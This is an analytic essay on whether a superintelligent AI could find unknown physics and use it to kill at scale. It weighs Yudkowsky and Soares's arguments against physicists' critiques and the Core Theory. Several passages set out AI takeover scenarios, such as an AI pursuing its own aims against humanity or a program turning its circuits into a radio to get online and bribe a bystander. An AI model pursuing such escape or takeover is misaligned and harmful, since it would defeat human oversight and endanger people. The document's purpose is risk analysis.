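# Could a capable AI discover new physics and use it to cause mass harm?

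## What exactly is being claimed?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) discuss the danger that an AI system could discover physical principles or effects unknown to people and use them to kill on a large scale. The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Critics, several of them physicists or engineers, reply that discovery requires observations, instruments and time, no matter how intelligent the discoverer is.

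*Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, calls an agent strongly uncontainable if its best plans rely on facts we lack, so that we would not expect a plan to work even if someone showed it to us. Its example is someone from the 10th century who sees the design of an air conditioner and has no reason to expect it to cool a house. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives a similar example, in which a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from the people below because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

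Yudkowsky and Soares's claim concerns laws and effects that already hold but that nobody has found yet, so none of this involves breaking the laws of physics. People commonly object that it does, and *We'd Lose*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists this among the objections the book answers.

### Superintelligence and mass harm

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word in about this sense. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, quotes them as describing a system that exceeds every human "at almost every mental task" and is "smarter than humanity collectively". The second standard is higher, and much higher in physics, where modern discoveries often come from thousands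 of people working with shared instruments. An AI that was better than any single physicist might still be less capable than the whole profession.

Copying and speed are supposed to close that gap. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that machines could duplicate themselves and trade experiences, and they estimate how fast a machine might think. A transistor switches billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neuron firing. At a billion operations a second, it could do that work a million times a second, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They offer the figure to illustrate what physics permits, not to forecast the speed of any particular machine. The figure also covers only thinking,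 since a faster mind does not make a crystal grow faster or a detector collect more particles.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) questions whether "smarter than humans" means anything, because he sees intelligence as many separate abilities rather than a single quantity. He notes that squirrels are better than people at remembering where they left thousands of acorns, and calculators are better at arithmetic. The point is fair, but it weakens the argument about physics less than it might weaken others, because that argument only requires an AI to surpass humans in the abilities used for discovery and engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that a strong lead on one or two dimensions may be enough.

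*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes recognising superintelligence by its capacity for creative and disruptive insights, such as the theory of relativity. This is a reasonable test, but using it as a definition would assume the answer to one of the questions in dispute. If a system counts as superintelligent only when it can make discoveries like Einstein's, then a superintelligence can make them by definition. We still wouldn't know whether any machine could make such discoveries from the evidence available to it.

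Mass harm here means anything from killing the population of a large city to killing everyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Destroying a city would require much less from new physics, since one new kind of explosive might be enough. Killing everyone would require a weapon that spreads by itself, a weapon that acts on the whole planet, or the use of a great many weapons.

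The question covers two quite different situations. An AI system could pursue its own aims, with people as its victims or obstacles, or a person, group or government could use the system as a tool. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes AI takeover from takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence. It also lists new destructive technologies as a separate challenge, including some that "we haven't yet concretely anticipated".

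The distinction between an AI working for a government and one working in secret matters for the physics as well as the politics. A government can give its system laboratories, rare materials and a test range, which a system working in secret would have to obtain without anyone noticing. But a human user also has to decide whether to trust a device that no human can check. If the system gives the user a good explanation, someone understands the weapon before it is used, and its use is less of a surprise.

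### Three meanings of "new physics"

People who argue about AI and new physics often have different things in mind, and the case for each rests on different evidence.

In the most dramatic sense, new physics means a fundamental particle, force or law that is not part of today's established theories. Electricity was once missing from established theory in this way. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton understood optics and gravity, but he lived about a century before Michael Faraday, whose experiments helped to make electricity a science. Brooks thinks Newton could not have explained even roughly what the phone was. He might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold, and he would not have known that it needed charging.

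A second meaning is an emergent phenomenon, which is collective behaviour of many parts that follows from known laws but that nobody predicted from them. The standard example is superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some materials when they are cold enough, which the magnets in most hospital MRI scanners depend on. The electrons and atoms in a superconductor obey the same quantum mechanics as those in a copper wire, with no new force involved. Yet experimenters found the effect in the laboratory before theorists could explain it.

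The third meaning is a new device built from known effects. Memory cards are an example, which Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the supplement. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books in the world contained about a petabit (10¹⁵ bits) of information. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit, he calculated that it would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, or about 0.125 millimetres. A 2-terabyte microSD card today holds about 1/57 of that amount in a storage element 0.6 millimetres along each side. Engineers needed decades of work to get that close, but they needed no laws of nature beyond those Feynman already knew when he made his calculation.

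The most detailed version of the proponents' case belongs under this third heading. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to explore very small machines, and they argue from biology that such machines are possible. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide (a thousandth of a millimetre) that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, can assemble an enormous range of structures from one set of parts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that evolution left much room for improvement. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, and natural selection works by small changes to existing designs, so it rarely reaches designs that need several changes at once. All of this is known chemistry, but nobody has a design for such machines, and Yudkowsky and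 Soares concede that physical possibility "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it".

The argument is therefore much stronger for some meanings of "new physics" than for others, and a meaning that strengthens one part of it can weaken another. Undiscovered devices almost certainly exist, since engineers invent new ones all the time. But if a device runs on known effects, a competent physicist who was shown the plan could, at least in principle, check it. Such a device can still surprise people who never see the plan or see it too late, but it does not fit the definition of strong uncontainability very well.

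A new fundamental law would fit that definition perfectly, but it is unclear whether there is one that anyone could use. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a superintelligence may understand physics in a more refined way than we do but argues that it "very likely won't overturn laws already known". However, a new law can add to the known ones without overturning them, as the laws of the nuclear forces did. There may still be little room for a usable new law if experiments have already covered most of the conditions that people or machines can create.

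Emergent phenomena lie in between. The laws are known, but atoms can be combined in a vast number of ways, and the behaviour of most combinations is too hard to calculate, so some could behave in ways that experts would not anticipate from a blueprint. The claim that AI could discover new physics is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of these is meant. Algae, for example, can't be used to defend the claim and then support conclusions about unknown forces.

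### The argument in five steps

Neither side usually sets the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. There are physical effects that people do not know about and that someone could put to use.
2. An AI system could find them with the data and the experiments it can get.
3. The system, or people working with it, could turn what it found into something built.
4. The result could kill on a large scale before anyone understood it.
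5. The system or its user would want to do this.

The first step of the argument depends heavily on the new physics being usable. Physicists agree that their theories are incomplete, but an effect that appears only inside a collapsing star would not help anyone build a weapon on Earth.

Most of the critics doubt that an AI could find the effects, for two unrelated reasons. The first is a lack of evidence, which would limit any mind, even a superintelligence, because no reasoner can tell which of two theories is correct if they agree on everything it has observed. The second is a lack of the right kind of reasoning. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that generative AI is good at finding patterns and getting better at formal proof but has no mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. Its test case is general relativity, Einstein's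 theory of gravity, which was discovered when observations were scarce. If Zahavy is right, this limit applies to the present family of systems. A superintelligence as defined above would have the missing ability, so his objection bears on whether current methods will produce one.

An AI that worked out how to build something would still have to build it. Kraus accepts that simulation and careful use of existing data could greatly speed up research, but doubts that microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy to build, especially for a system only moderately better than people. Brooks illustrates how slowly physical equipment changes even when the knowledge is old. Most factories run on a type of controller that dates from 1968, and one large manufacturer of these controllers told him it aims for three software upgrades every 20 years. A determined superintelligence would not wait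 for ordinary factories to modernise, but it would have to start with existing equipment.

The fourth step makes two claims, that the effect would be lethal and that people would not understand it. Either can be true without the other. Nuclear weapons are lethal but well understood, and an effect that nobody can explain may be harmless. The argument depends on both claims because people who understand what is happening have some chance to stop it or shelter from it.

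The fifth step concerns motives, and physics has no bearing on it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that nobody can yet control what it will want. Kraus and many others think this much less settled. A human user's motives are a matter of psychology and politics. The other four steps can be examined without settling the motive, so the discussion below assumes one.

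The argument needs every step, so its probability is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, five steps at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent, and five at 50 per cent give about 3 per cent. A system able to find an unknown effect would probably also be a good engineer, so multiplying five separate guesses as if the steps were independent will give too low an answer.

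### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strongest form of the argument. They think a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, partly because it could draw on areas of science that people do not yet understand. They say in their supplement that the need for experiments would probably not hinder it much.

Among the critics, titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, disputes Yudkowsky's older claim about how much physics a superintelligence could infer from a few video frames of a falling apple. He answers that "Intelligence is not magic" and that deductions need suitable observations. He allows that an AI could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and says that physicists a thousand times smarter than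 today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Brooks objects to the form of the argument more than to any one step. He says that if a future technology is so far from ours that nobody can state its limits, then no claim about it can be refuted, and belief in it is a matter of faith.

Many people who worry about AI do not base their argument on new physics. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, states the basic case without mentioning new physics in a 2025 review of the book: nobody knows how to give an AI specific goals, AI is getting smarter quickly, and humans displaced other animals by being smarter than they were. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent, and guesses that Yudkowsky's institute would say 95 to 99 per cent. Both figures cover every way AI might turn against people, so neither is an estimate of the risk from a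 weapon based on unknown physics.

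## What does the story of sending a blueprint to the past show?

The air conditioner that illustrates strong uncontainability comes from a longer story about keeping a house cool. In the story, someone asks a person in the 10th century how people might do this a thousand years later. He understands the problem and makes sensible suggestions, such as building the house somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. He would not think of an air conditioner, even if he thought faster or harder. The exact blueprint would not help him either, because he does not know how temperature and pressure are related or that electricity can drive a motor.

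Few people would dispute the story itself. They disagree about how closely people facing a superintelligence would resemble the man with the blueprint.

### How the air conditioner works

An air conditioner works because a liquid boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, where the air is thin, and about 120 °C in a pressure cooker. The fluid in an air conditioner, called the refrigerant, behaves the same way at lower temperatures. R-134a, which carmakers used for decades, boils at about 5 °C under 3.5 atmospheres of pressure and at about 45 °C under 11.5 atmospheres. Boiling absorbs heat and condensing releases it, so an engineer can change the pressure to make the fluid collect heat in one place and release it in another.

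On a day when it is 25 °C indoors and 35 °C outside, the cycle runs like this:

1. Liquid refrigerant at low pressure flows through a coil of tubing inside the house. It boils at 5 °C and draws the heat for boiling from the warmer air of the room.
2. A compressor, driven by a motor, squeezes the vapour to high pressure, which also makes it hot.
3. The vapour flows through another coil outdoors. It is now hotter than the outside air, so it loses heat and condenses into a liquid at about 45 °C.
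4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve to the low-pressure side, where its temperature drops back to 5 °C, and the cycle starts again.

Heat therefore moves from a cool room to a hot street. It never does this on its own, so the motor has to do work to move it. For each unit of work, no machine can remove more than *T*c / (*T*h − *T*c) units of heat, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of the cold and hot coils in kelvins. Here the limit is 278 / 40, or about 7 units. Real machines remove perhaps 3 or 4.

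A 10th-century reader would already know a little of this. People in hot countries had long kept water cool in porous jars, which lose heat as water seeps through the clay and evaporates. The compressor would baffle him, since squeezing a gas until it is hot seems a strange way to cool a house. If he built the machine with both coils in the same room, it would make the room warmer, because all the work of the motor ends up as heat.

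### Weak and strong uncontainability

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, distinguishes this kind of ignorance from ordinary unpredictability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a field when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds, or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a beginner, but only within the game, because the beginner knows it will not knock the pieces over. The beginner also knows the rules, so he can at least see what each move does to the position.

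Strong uncontainability also requires the agent to use facts that we lack. In this essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner whose designers used facts unknown to someone in the 11th century. That person sees only a sketch of the machine, and nobody runs it for him or explains how it works.

A few lessons on pressure and heat would change the reader's mind, so he lacks information rather than the ability to understand. No lesson would help a chimpanzee with the same sketch. The air conditioner story is no evidence either way about whether a superintelligence could have plans that nobody could ever explain to us.

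An agent can also be strongly uncontainable in one field but not in another. No amount of intelligence will beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly. But Yudkowsky points out that the computer playing the game is also a physical object. A program that learned to use its own circuits as a radio transmitter could get onto the internet and offer a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch the opponent.

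People who expect a powerful AI to be strongly uncontainable tend to give one of two reasons. Some point to rich, partly unexplored fields, usually human psychology, which is very complicated and where the tricks that work on people have often been surprising. Others argue from history that people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both were the same species, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

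The usual counterargument is that we understand some fields well enough to rule things out. Chemists have measured the behaviour of atoms precisely enough to be confident that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing them. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, is also weak evidence that some very powerful technologies, such as faster-than-light travel, are impossible.

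The standard example for strong uncontainability thus comes from psychology, while the one against it comes from chemistry. If these examples are a guide, a superintelligence is more likely to surprise us by what it can get people to do than by what it can do with matter. The argument from history does apply to physics, but its strength depends on how closely the gaps in our knowledge resemble those in the 10th century.

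### The blacksmith, the Aztecs and the portal

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a version of the same story. According to Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the chapter "We'd Lose" has an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare people confronted by a superintelligence to Aztecs facing guns, and their best guess is that it would use technology we did not even think possible. Quirk finds the chapter strong and agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less satisfied with another part of the book, where an AI grows smarter and invents new options for itself. He thinks this takes a leap of creativity that the book does not prove an AI could make.

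Yudkowsky expanded the Aztec comparison in 2025 on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*. In his version, some Aztecs on the coast see a ship approaching that is bigger than any their people could build. One isn't worried, because a ship can hold only so many men and the Aztec warriors are strong. Another suggests that people who build better ships may also have better weapons, perhaps a stick that they point at you, and it makes a noise and you fall over. The obvious reply is that he is making this up, since nobody knows how to make such a stick.

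The man who worries is right, and for a sensible reason. He cannot justify his worry about the stick in particular, but the ship is evidence that the strangers have abilities his own people lack, and those abilities probably extend beyond shipbuilding. Ships and guns came from the same society, with the same foundries, workshops and long practice in working metal, so one was good evidence of the other. An AI's brilliance at mathematics or programming is weaker evidence that it could develop weapons, because neither requires handling any material.

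Guns also played a smaller part in the real conquest than in the story. The Spaniards who took the Aztec capital in 1521 had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's people. The Aztecs could also adapt to guns without understanding gunpowder, because after the first few shots they knew that a gun killed at a distance and took time to reload. An unknown effect gives its user the advantage of surprise only until the victims have seen it work, unless the first use defeats them.

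In Yudkowsky's other variant, people in 1825 learn that a portal to 2025 is about to open. They reason that their soldiers are brave and that few enemies can fit through at once. Then a tank rolls out, followed by someone with a tactical nuclear weapon.

The tank and the nuclear weapon are different kinds of surprise. By 1825, armies had used cannon for centuries, and that year the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in England with a steam locomotive pulling the train. An engineer of the time could not have built a tank from drawings, but he would probably have recognised an armoured, self-propelled carriage with a gun on it, and he would have seen why it was dangerous. The nuclear weapon depends on facts that nobody knew in 1825, such as that atoms have nuclei. A chemist who read that a few kilograms of metal could destroy a town would have dismissed the claim, even after studying the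 drawings.

So only the nuclear weapon fits the definition of strong uncontainability. The tank is a new device built from effects that people in 1825 largely knew, yet a battalion of tanks would have beaten any army of the time. The portal story is good evidence that a large technological lead wins battles, but much weaker evidence that the lead has to include new physics.

### Who did the experiments?

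In every version of the story, the device comes from people who already have the knowledge behind it. Engineers in the 20th century could design an air conditioner because generations of experimenters had measured how gases behave, learned how to generate electric current and tried many machines that didn't work. An AI would start with today's data and instruments, without the results of experiments that nobody has done yet.

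A closer parallel would be a genius born in the 10th century who has to invent the air conditioner himself. Yudkowsky says the ordinary reader fails because he lacks certain facts, not only because he thinks too slowly. The genius would lack the same facts and would have to get them by observing and experimenting. His intelligence would help only if it made that work much shorter.

A 10th-century genius might well have discovered some of the physics behind an air conditioner with the tools of the time. People in Southeast Asia traditionally lit fires with a fire piston, a small closed tube in which a quick push on a plunger heats the air enough to ignite tinder. A good 10th-century craftsman could have made one, so anyone who thought to look could have found at least part of the relation between pressure and temperature. Electricity would have taken longer, since the genius would have needed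 batteries or magnets and wire before he could learn much about it. The air-conditioner story cannot settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the need for experiments would hardly slow a superintelligence down, because the experiments in the story were finished before the blueprint was sent.

The people who send the blueprint also have the advantage of knowing that the machine works. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* explains that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board with a good chance of it working the first time, because each chip behaves very predictably when used as specified. Nobody has equally well-studied parts for tiny molecular machines, so a new design for one would need testing. This is even more true of a device based on an effect that nobody has yet observed, because its first blueprint would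 be closer to a guess than to the finished drawing in the story.

### Building without understanding

The man with the blueprint also could not have built the machine in the 10th century. He would have needed metal tubing that does not leak at more than ten times atmospheric pressure, a pure refrigerant that he could not find in nature, a compressor with tight seals, a motor and a supply of power. Even after experimenters had learned to make things cold by evaporating liquids, engineers took generations to develop machines that could cool a building.

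People who received a design from an AI today would be much better equipped than the recipients in the story. They could machine parts to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and order most chemicals by post, which makes the danger more realistic than the story in one respect. But it also makes it harder to suppose that a usable effect is still undiscovered, because engineers and scientists have had many chances to stumble on any effect that needs only standard parts under ordinary conditions. If a device needs new materials or extreme conditions, someone has to make the equipment first, which takes time and may attract attention.

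But builders do not always need a theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of how engines turn heat into work in 1824, more than a century later. Denis Papin and others had already experimented with steam and pressure, so Newcomen was not working in complete ignorance. James Watt later made the engine far more useful by adding a separate condenser, after his friend Joseph Black had studied the heat that water absorbs when it boils. People still argue about how much Watt owed to Black's work, but both engines were in use long before there was a complete theory of heat.

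The history of the steam engine supports both sides of the argument. Proponents can use it to argue that an AI might exploit an effect it could not fully explain, and that people in a workshop might build a device for it without knowing the device's purpose. Critics can reply that Newcomen and Watt made progress by building engines and watching them fail, so an AI without a full theory would need a workshop and time to experiment.

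A working machine would also have convinced the 10th-century reader. If someone had helped him build and start the air conditioner, he could have felt the cold coil and believed that it worked without understanding the theory. This is little comfort with a weapon, since people might learn what it does only by switching it on, when it could already cause harm.

### A better-informed reader

The 10th-century reader of the blueprint did not know what heat was, what air was made of or how matter was put together. Almost any machine could have surprised him, because he had no laws precise enough to rule much out. But a physicist today who received plans from the year 3000 could ask where the device's energy comes from, how much it could release, and what happens to the atoms in it. She might not work out what the device was for, but she could rule out many possibilities, and any part of the plan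 that seemed to break a well-tested law would stand out.

She could still be badly wrong about materials. In 1985 physicists knew of no superconductor that worked above about 23 kelvins, or −250 °C. Suppose they had received a recipe for grinding compounds of yttrium, barium and copper together and baking them into a ceramic, with a note that the ceramic would lose all electrical resistance when cooled to 93 kelvins. Most ceramics are insulators, and few experts would have believed the note. The recipe works, and researchers found it in 1987. This example is a fairer test of the blueprint story than the air conditioner, because physicists in 1985 knew the laws that govern electrons and atoms and had the equipment to follow the recipe.

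It is also a smaller surprise, because the doubters of 1985 could have checked the claim by baking a sample and measuring it. An expert's disbelief is dangerous mainly when she never receives the plan or when the first test is the attack.

### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks's story of Newton and the iPhone, published in MIT Technology Review, has much the same form as Yudkowsky's, but Brooks uses it to argue the opposite. He sets it in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, which Newton knew. Newton sees the screen light up in the dark, watches a film of the English countryside, hears church music and pages through his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. He then learns that the phone can also take photographs, act as a mirror, do arithmetic very fast, count his steps and let him talk to people anywhere in the world.

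Every demonstration makes it harder for Newton to say what the phone cannot do. He could reasonably but wrongly think that it never needs charging, since prisms work forever, and that it can make gold, since he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy. Brooks uses this to illustrate Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and he bases on it his complaint that nobody can refute claims about the power of future AI. He answers such claims by saying that "Nothing in the universe is without limit."

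Brooks and Yudkowsky describe two errors that the same ignorance can cause. The man with the air-conditioner blueprint expects too little of a device that works, while Newton expects too much of a phone. A person who does not understand a technology cannot reliably tell which mistake he is making. Neither example alone therefore shows whether we tend to underestimate or overestimate unknown technology.

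Newton was less helpless than Brooks suggests. He could have predicted that the phone would fall like a stone if he dropped it, and that it could not fly across the chapel without pushing against something. Both predictions follow from laws Newton discovered, which also apply to iPhones. People can work out limits on what a device can do without understanding it, to the extent that they know true laws that apply to it. We know many more such laws than Newton did, so we can sometimes test claims about magic-like technology, though much of what proponents say about unknown effects is still too vague to test.

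Newton would have been wrong about the phone, and a modern chemist is right that reagents cannot turn lead into gold. But physicists have done it in particle accelerators, in quantities far too small to see. The alchemists' goal was possible by a method that depended on physics they didn't know, although that method produces too little gold to make anyone rich.

Another answer to the charge of magic is that people already do seemingly impossible things without any new physics. The LessWrong essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives several examples. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a 19-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows on the buildings, and Trevor Rainbolt can identify a country from a photograph shown for a tenth of a second. Commenters replied that such feats come from narrow talent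 or long practice, and that a camera could capture what Wiltshire memorized. The examples make it plausible that an AI could astonish us, but none of them involves a previously unknown physical effect.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

When people ask exactly what a superintelligence would do, Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to chess. In a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, published as *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, he said that he could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, because if he could, he would be at least as good at chess as Stockfish. But he can predict that Stockfish will beat him, because he knows that its goal is to win and that it is much better at chess than he is. Likewise, he does not know what actions a superintelligence would take, but he expects it to achieve its goals.

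The logic is sound and common. Chess organisations, for example, use the Elo rating system to predict results. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of the available points. For a gap of 800 points, that is about 1 per cent, whatever openings the two players choose.

But Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. Proponents instead cite historical defeats, such as the Aztecs' defeat and the displacement of animals by humans. The winners in those cases had advantages besides intelligence, including numbers, allies, immunity to disease and tools that their ancestors had developed.

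Chess players also know the rules, and the rules limit what skill can do. A world champion left with only a king cannot win, because a lone king can never give checkmate. Nobody knows the complete rules of physics. Imagine a version of chess that may have extra legal moves, which players can find only by trying things on the board. The stronger player will probably be better at finding them. But if there are no extra moves, or if finding one takes longer than the game, his skill at searching doesn't help him. If his ordinary chess is good enough, we can still expect him to win without extra moves.

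Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to technology in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They say it is hard to predict exactly which technologies a superintelligence would have, but easier to predict that they would run close to the physical limits. Engineers can work out those limits only from laws they already know, so this is a forecast about extremely good engineering within today's physics. One speculative technology in the book's scenario is an artificial ribosome, which human researchers are already trying to make.

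The chess reply therefore supports the general prediction that a sufficiently superior opponent would win somehow. Predicting that it would win by using unknown physics is much more specific, like predicting which opening Stockfish will play. Someone can accept everything Yudkowsky says about Stockfish and still think that a superintelligence would use a virus, a cyberattack or ordinary bombs, because those already work.

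## Is there unknown physics left that could be put to use?

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life. This is the strongest case that little usable physics is left to find.

His claim is only about the particles and forces themselves, under a limited range of conditions. He expects physicists to find more particles and forces, and he says it would be ludicrous to claim that we understand everything that particles combine to form. The known laws, which he calls the Core Theory, are the Standard Model of particle physics plus general relativity where gravity is not extremely strong. If we set aside nuclear reactions, the objects around us consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nuclei, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity.

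The conditions that matter are energies per particle, which physicists measure in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 eV, and a proton in a flying bullet has about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. When deuterium and tritium fuse, as they do in a hydrogen bomb, each reaction releases about 18 million eV. Carroll sets a generous upper limit for everyday life at 10⁹ eV, and colliders have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV, a hundred times higher.

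"Everyday life" therefore includes the inside of the Sun and of every bomb ever built. To go beyond the tested range, a weapon-maker would need more than 10¹¹ eV per particle. Accelerators can reach such energies, but only with tiny amounts of matter. A full beam in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful collider, contains about half a billionth of a gram of protons.

### Why heavy particles hardly matter

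A theory can agree with every measurement so far and still fail in a situation nobody has tested. Carroll answers this with effective field theory. Such a theory is accurate up to some energy scale and limits how much undiscovered physics above that scale can matter below it.

*The Standard Model effective field theory at work* (Isidori, Wilsch and Wyler, 2023) gives Newton's mechanics as a familiar example. Relativity corrects Newton's results by a fraction of about *v*²/*c*², where *v* is an object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway this is about 10⁻¹⁴, so engineers can ignore relativity, and those working before Einstein didn't need to know about it.

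Something similar happens with particles. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, which have no mass, and the strength of the exchange is proportional to 1/*E*², where *E* is the energy scale of the process. If they could also exchange an unknown particle whose mass corresponds to an energy *L*, its contribution would be proportional to 1/(*E*² + *L*²). When *L* is much larger than *E*, that is very nearly 1/*L*². If both particles couple to electrons equally strongly, dividing one by the other gives

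new effect / known effect ≈ (*E*/*L*)²

*Effective Field Theory* (2012) finds the same suppression for a hypothetical heavy boson called the Z′. But the estimate does not depend on guessing the right particle. Peskin (2020), in *Searching for New Physics using Precision Standard Model Measurements*, describes the general method, in which physicists add to the Standard Model every interaction that its symmetries permit. They divide the added interactions by powers of *L* to keep the units consistent, and the largest ordinary corrections are proportional to 1/*L*².

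Suppose that new physics begins at 1 TeV, or 10¹² eV, which the LHC can already partly explore.

| Process | Energy *E* | Typical effect of new physics, (*E*/*L*)² |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 1 eV | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Nuclear reaction | 1 MeV (10⁶ eV) | 10⁻¹² |
| High-energy collision | 100 GeV (10¹¹ eV) | 10⁻² |

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules. A change of one part in 10²⁴ in that energy would be about 26 eV, enough to break seven carbon bonds. The same calculation for a kilogram of completely fissioned uranium gives about 80 joules, enough to lift a bag of sugar eight metres.

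These are order-of-magnitude figures, and the rule has exceptions. A new interaction could be unusually strong for its energy scale. More importantly, the rule compares a new effect with a known one, so it is little help if the known laws forbid a process altogether. For example, the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force, has a mass of about 80 GeV, so the rule predicts that the force's effects at nuclear energies are roughly 10⁻¹⁰ of electromagnetism's. But only the weak force can turn a proton into a neutron, and the Sun could not burn hydrogen without that process.

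Physicists therefore look hard for processes that the Standard Model forbids. One possible interaction of this kind would give neutrinos their mass, and it shrinks only as 1/*L*. Another would make protons decay. Experimenters have watched huge tanks of water for such decays and found that if protons decay in the way theorists most often discuss, their average lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years. A tonne of water would then lose less than one proton every 30,000 years.

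### Where could a new particle hide?

The argument about heavy particles may not apply to light ones, so Carroll treats them separately. Quantum field theory implies that if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and produce the unknown particle and its antiparticle. Colliding ordinary particles with enough energy can therefore produce any particle that interacts noticeably with ordinary matter.

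They can also detect such particles without seeing them. Physicists used an earlier collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to measure how quickly the Z boson decays. The more kinds of light particle it can decay into, the faster it decays. The result corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and physicists know of three. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos hardly interact with us. Of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.

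An unknown force could also come from a field whose individual particles are undetectable, as with gravity. But laboratory experiments show that any such force acting over more than a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, the experiments Carroll cites do not rule out a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but such a force would be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

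Any undiscovered particle should therefore be very heavy, very rare or very weakly interacting. Heavy ones usually decay almost at once. Isidori and colleagues agree that we would already have found light ones if they interacted more than very weakly. In Carroll's view, the last new particle or force that anyone put to use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to arrange known particles.

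### What physicists still cannot explain

The Standard Model does not explain dark matter, dark energy or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and its original version gives neutrinos no mass. These gaps are strong reasons to expect new fundamental physics, but weaker reasons to expect any that people could use.

Dark matter is all around us, but it would make a poor fuel. By Carroll's figure, a litre of space near the Sun contains at most about 3 × 10¹¹ eV of it, counting its mass as energy, and it passes us at a few hundred kilometres a second. A machine that turned all the dark matter crossing it into energy would produce roughly 10 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 from full sunlight. Dark matter might have some other use, but it would need to affect ordinary matter, and physicists have spent decades looking for any sign that it does so except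 through gravity.

Quantum gravity is even less promising. *The effective field theory treatment of quantum gravity* (2012) explains that quantum mechanics and general relativity, often said to contradict each other, work together normally over a range of scales that includes the world around us. Serious problems start near the Planck scale, about 10²⁸ eV, for which the rule above gives an effect of 10⁻⁵⁶ in chemistry. Nobody knows the complete theory, but according to *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022), all the candidates must reduce to the same effective theory at low energies. Discovering which one is right would therefore make almost no difference to a machine on Earth.

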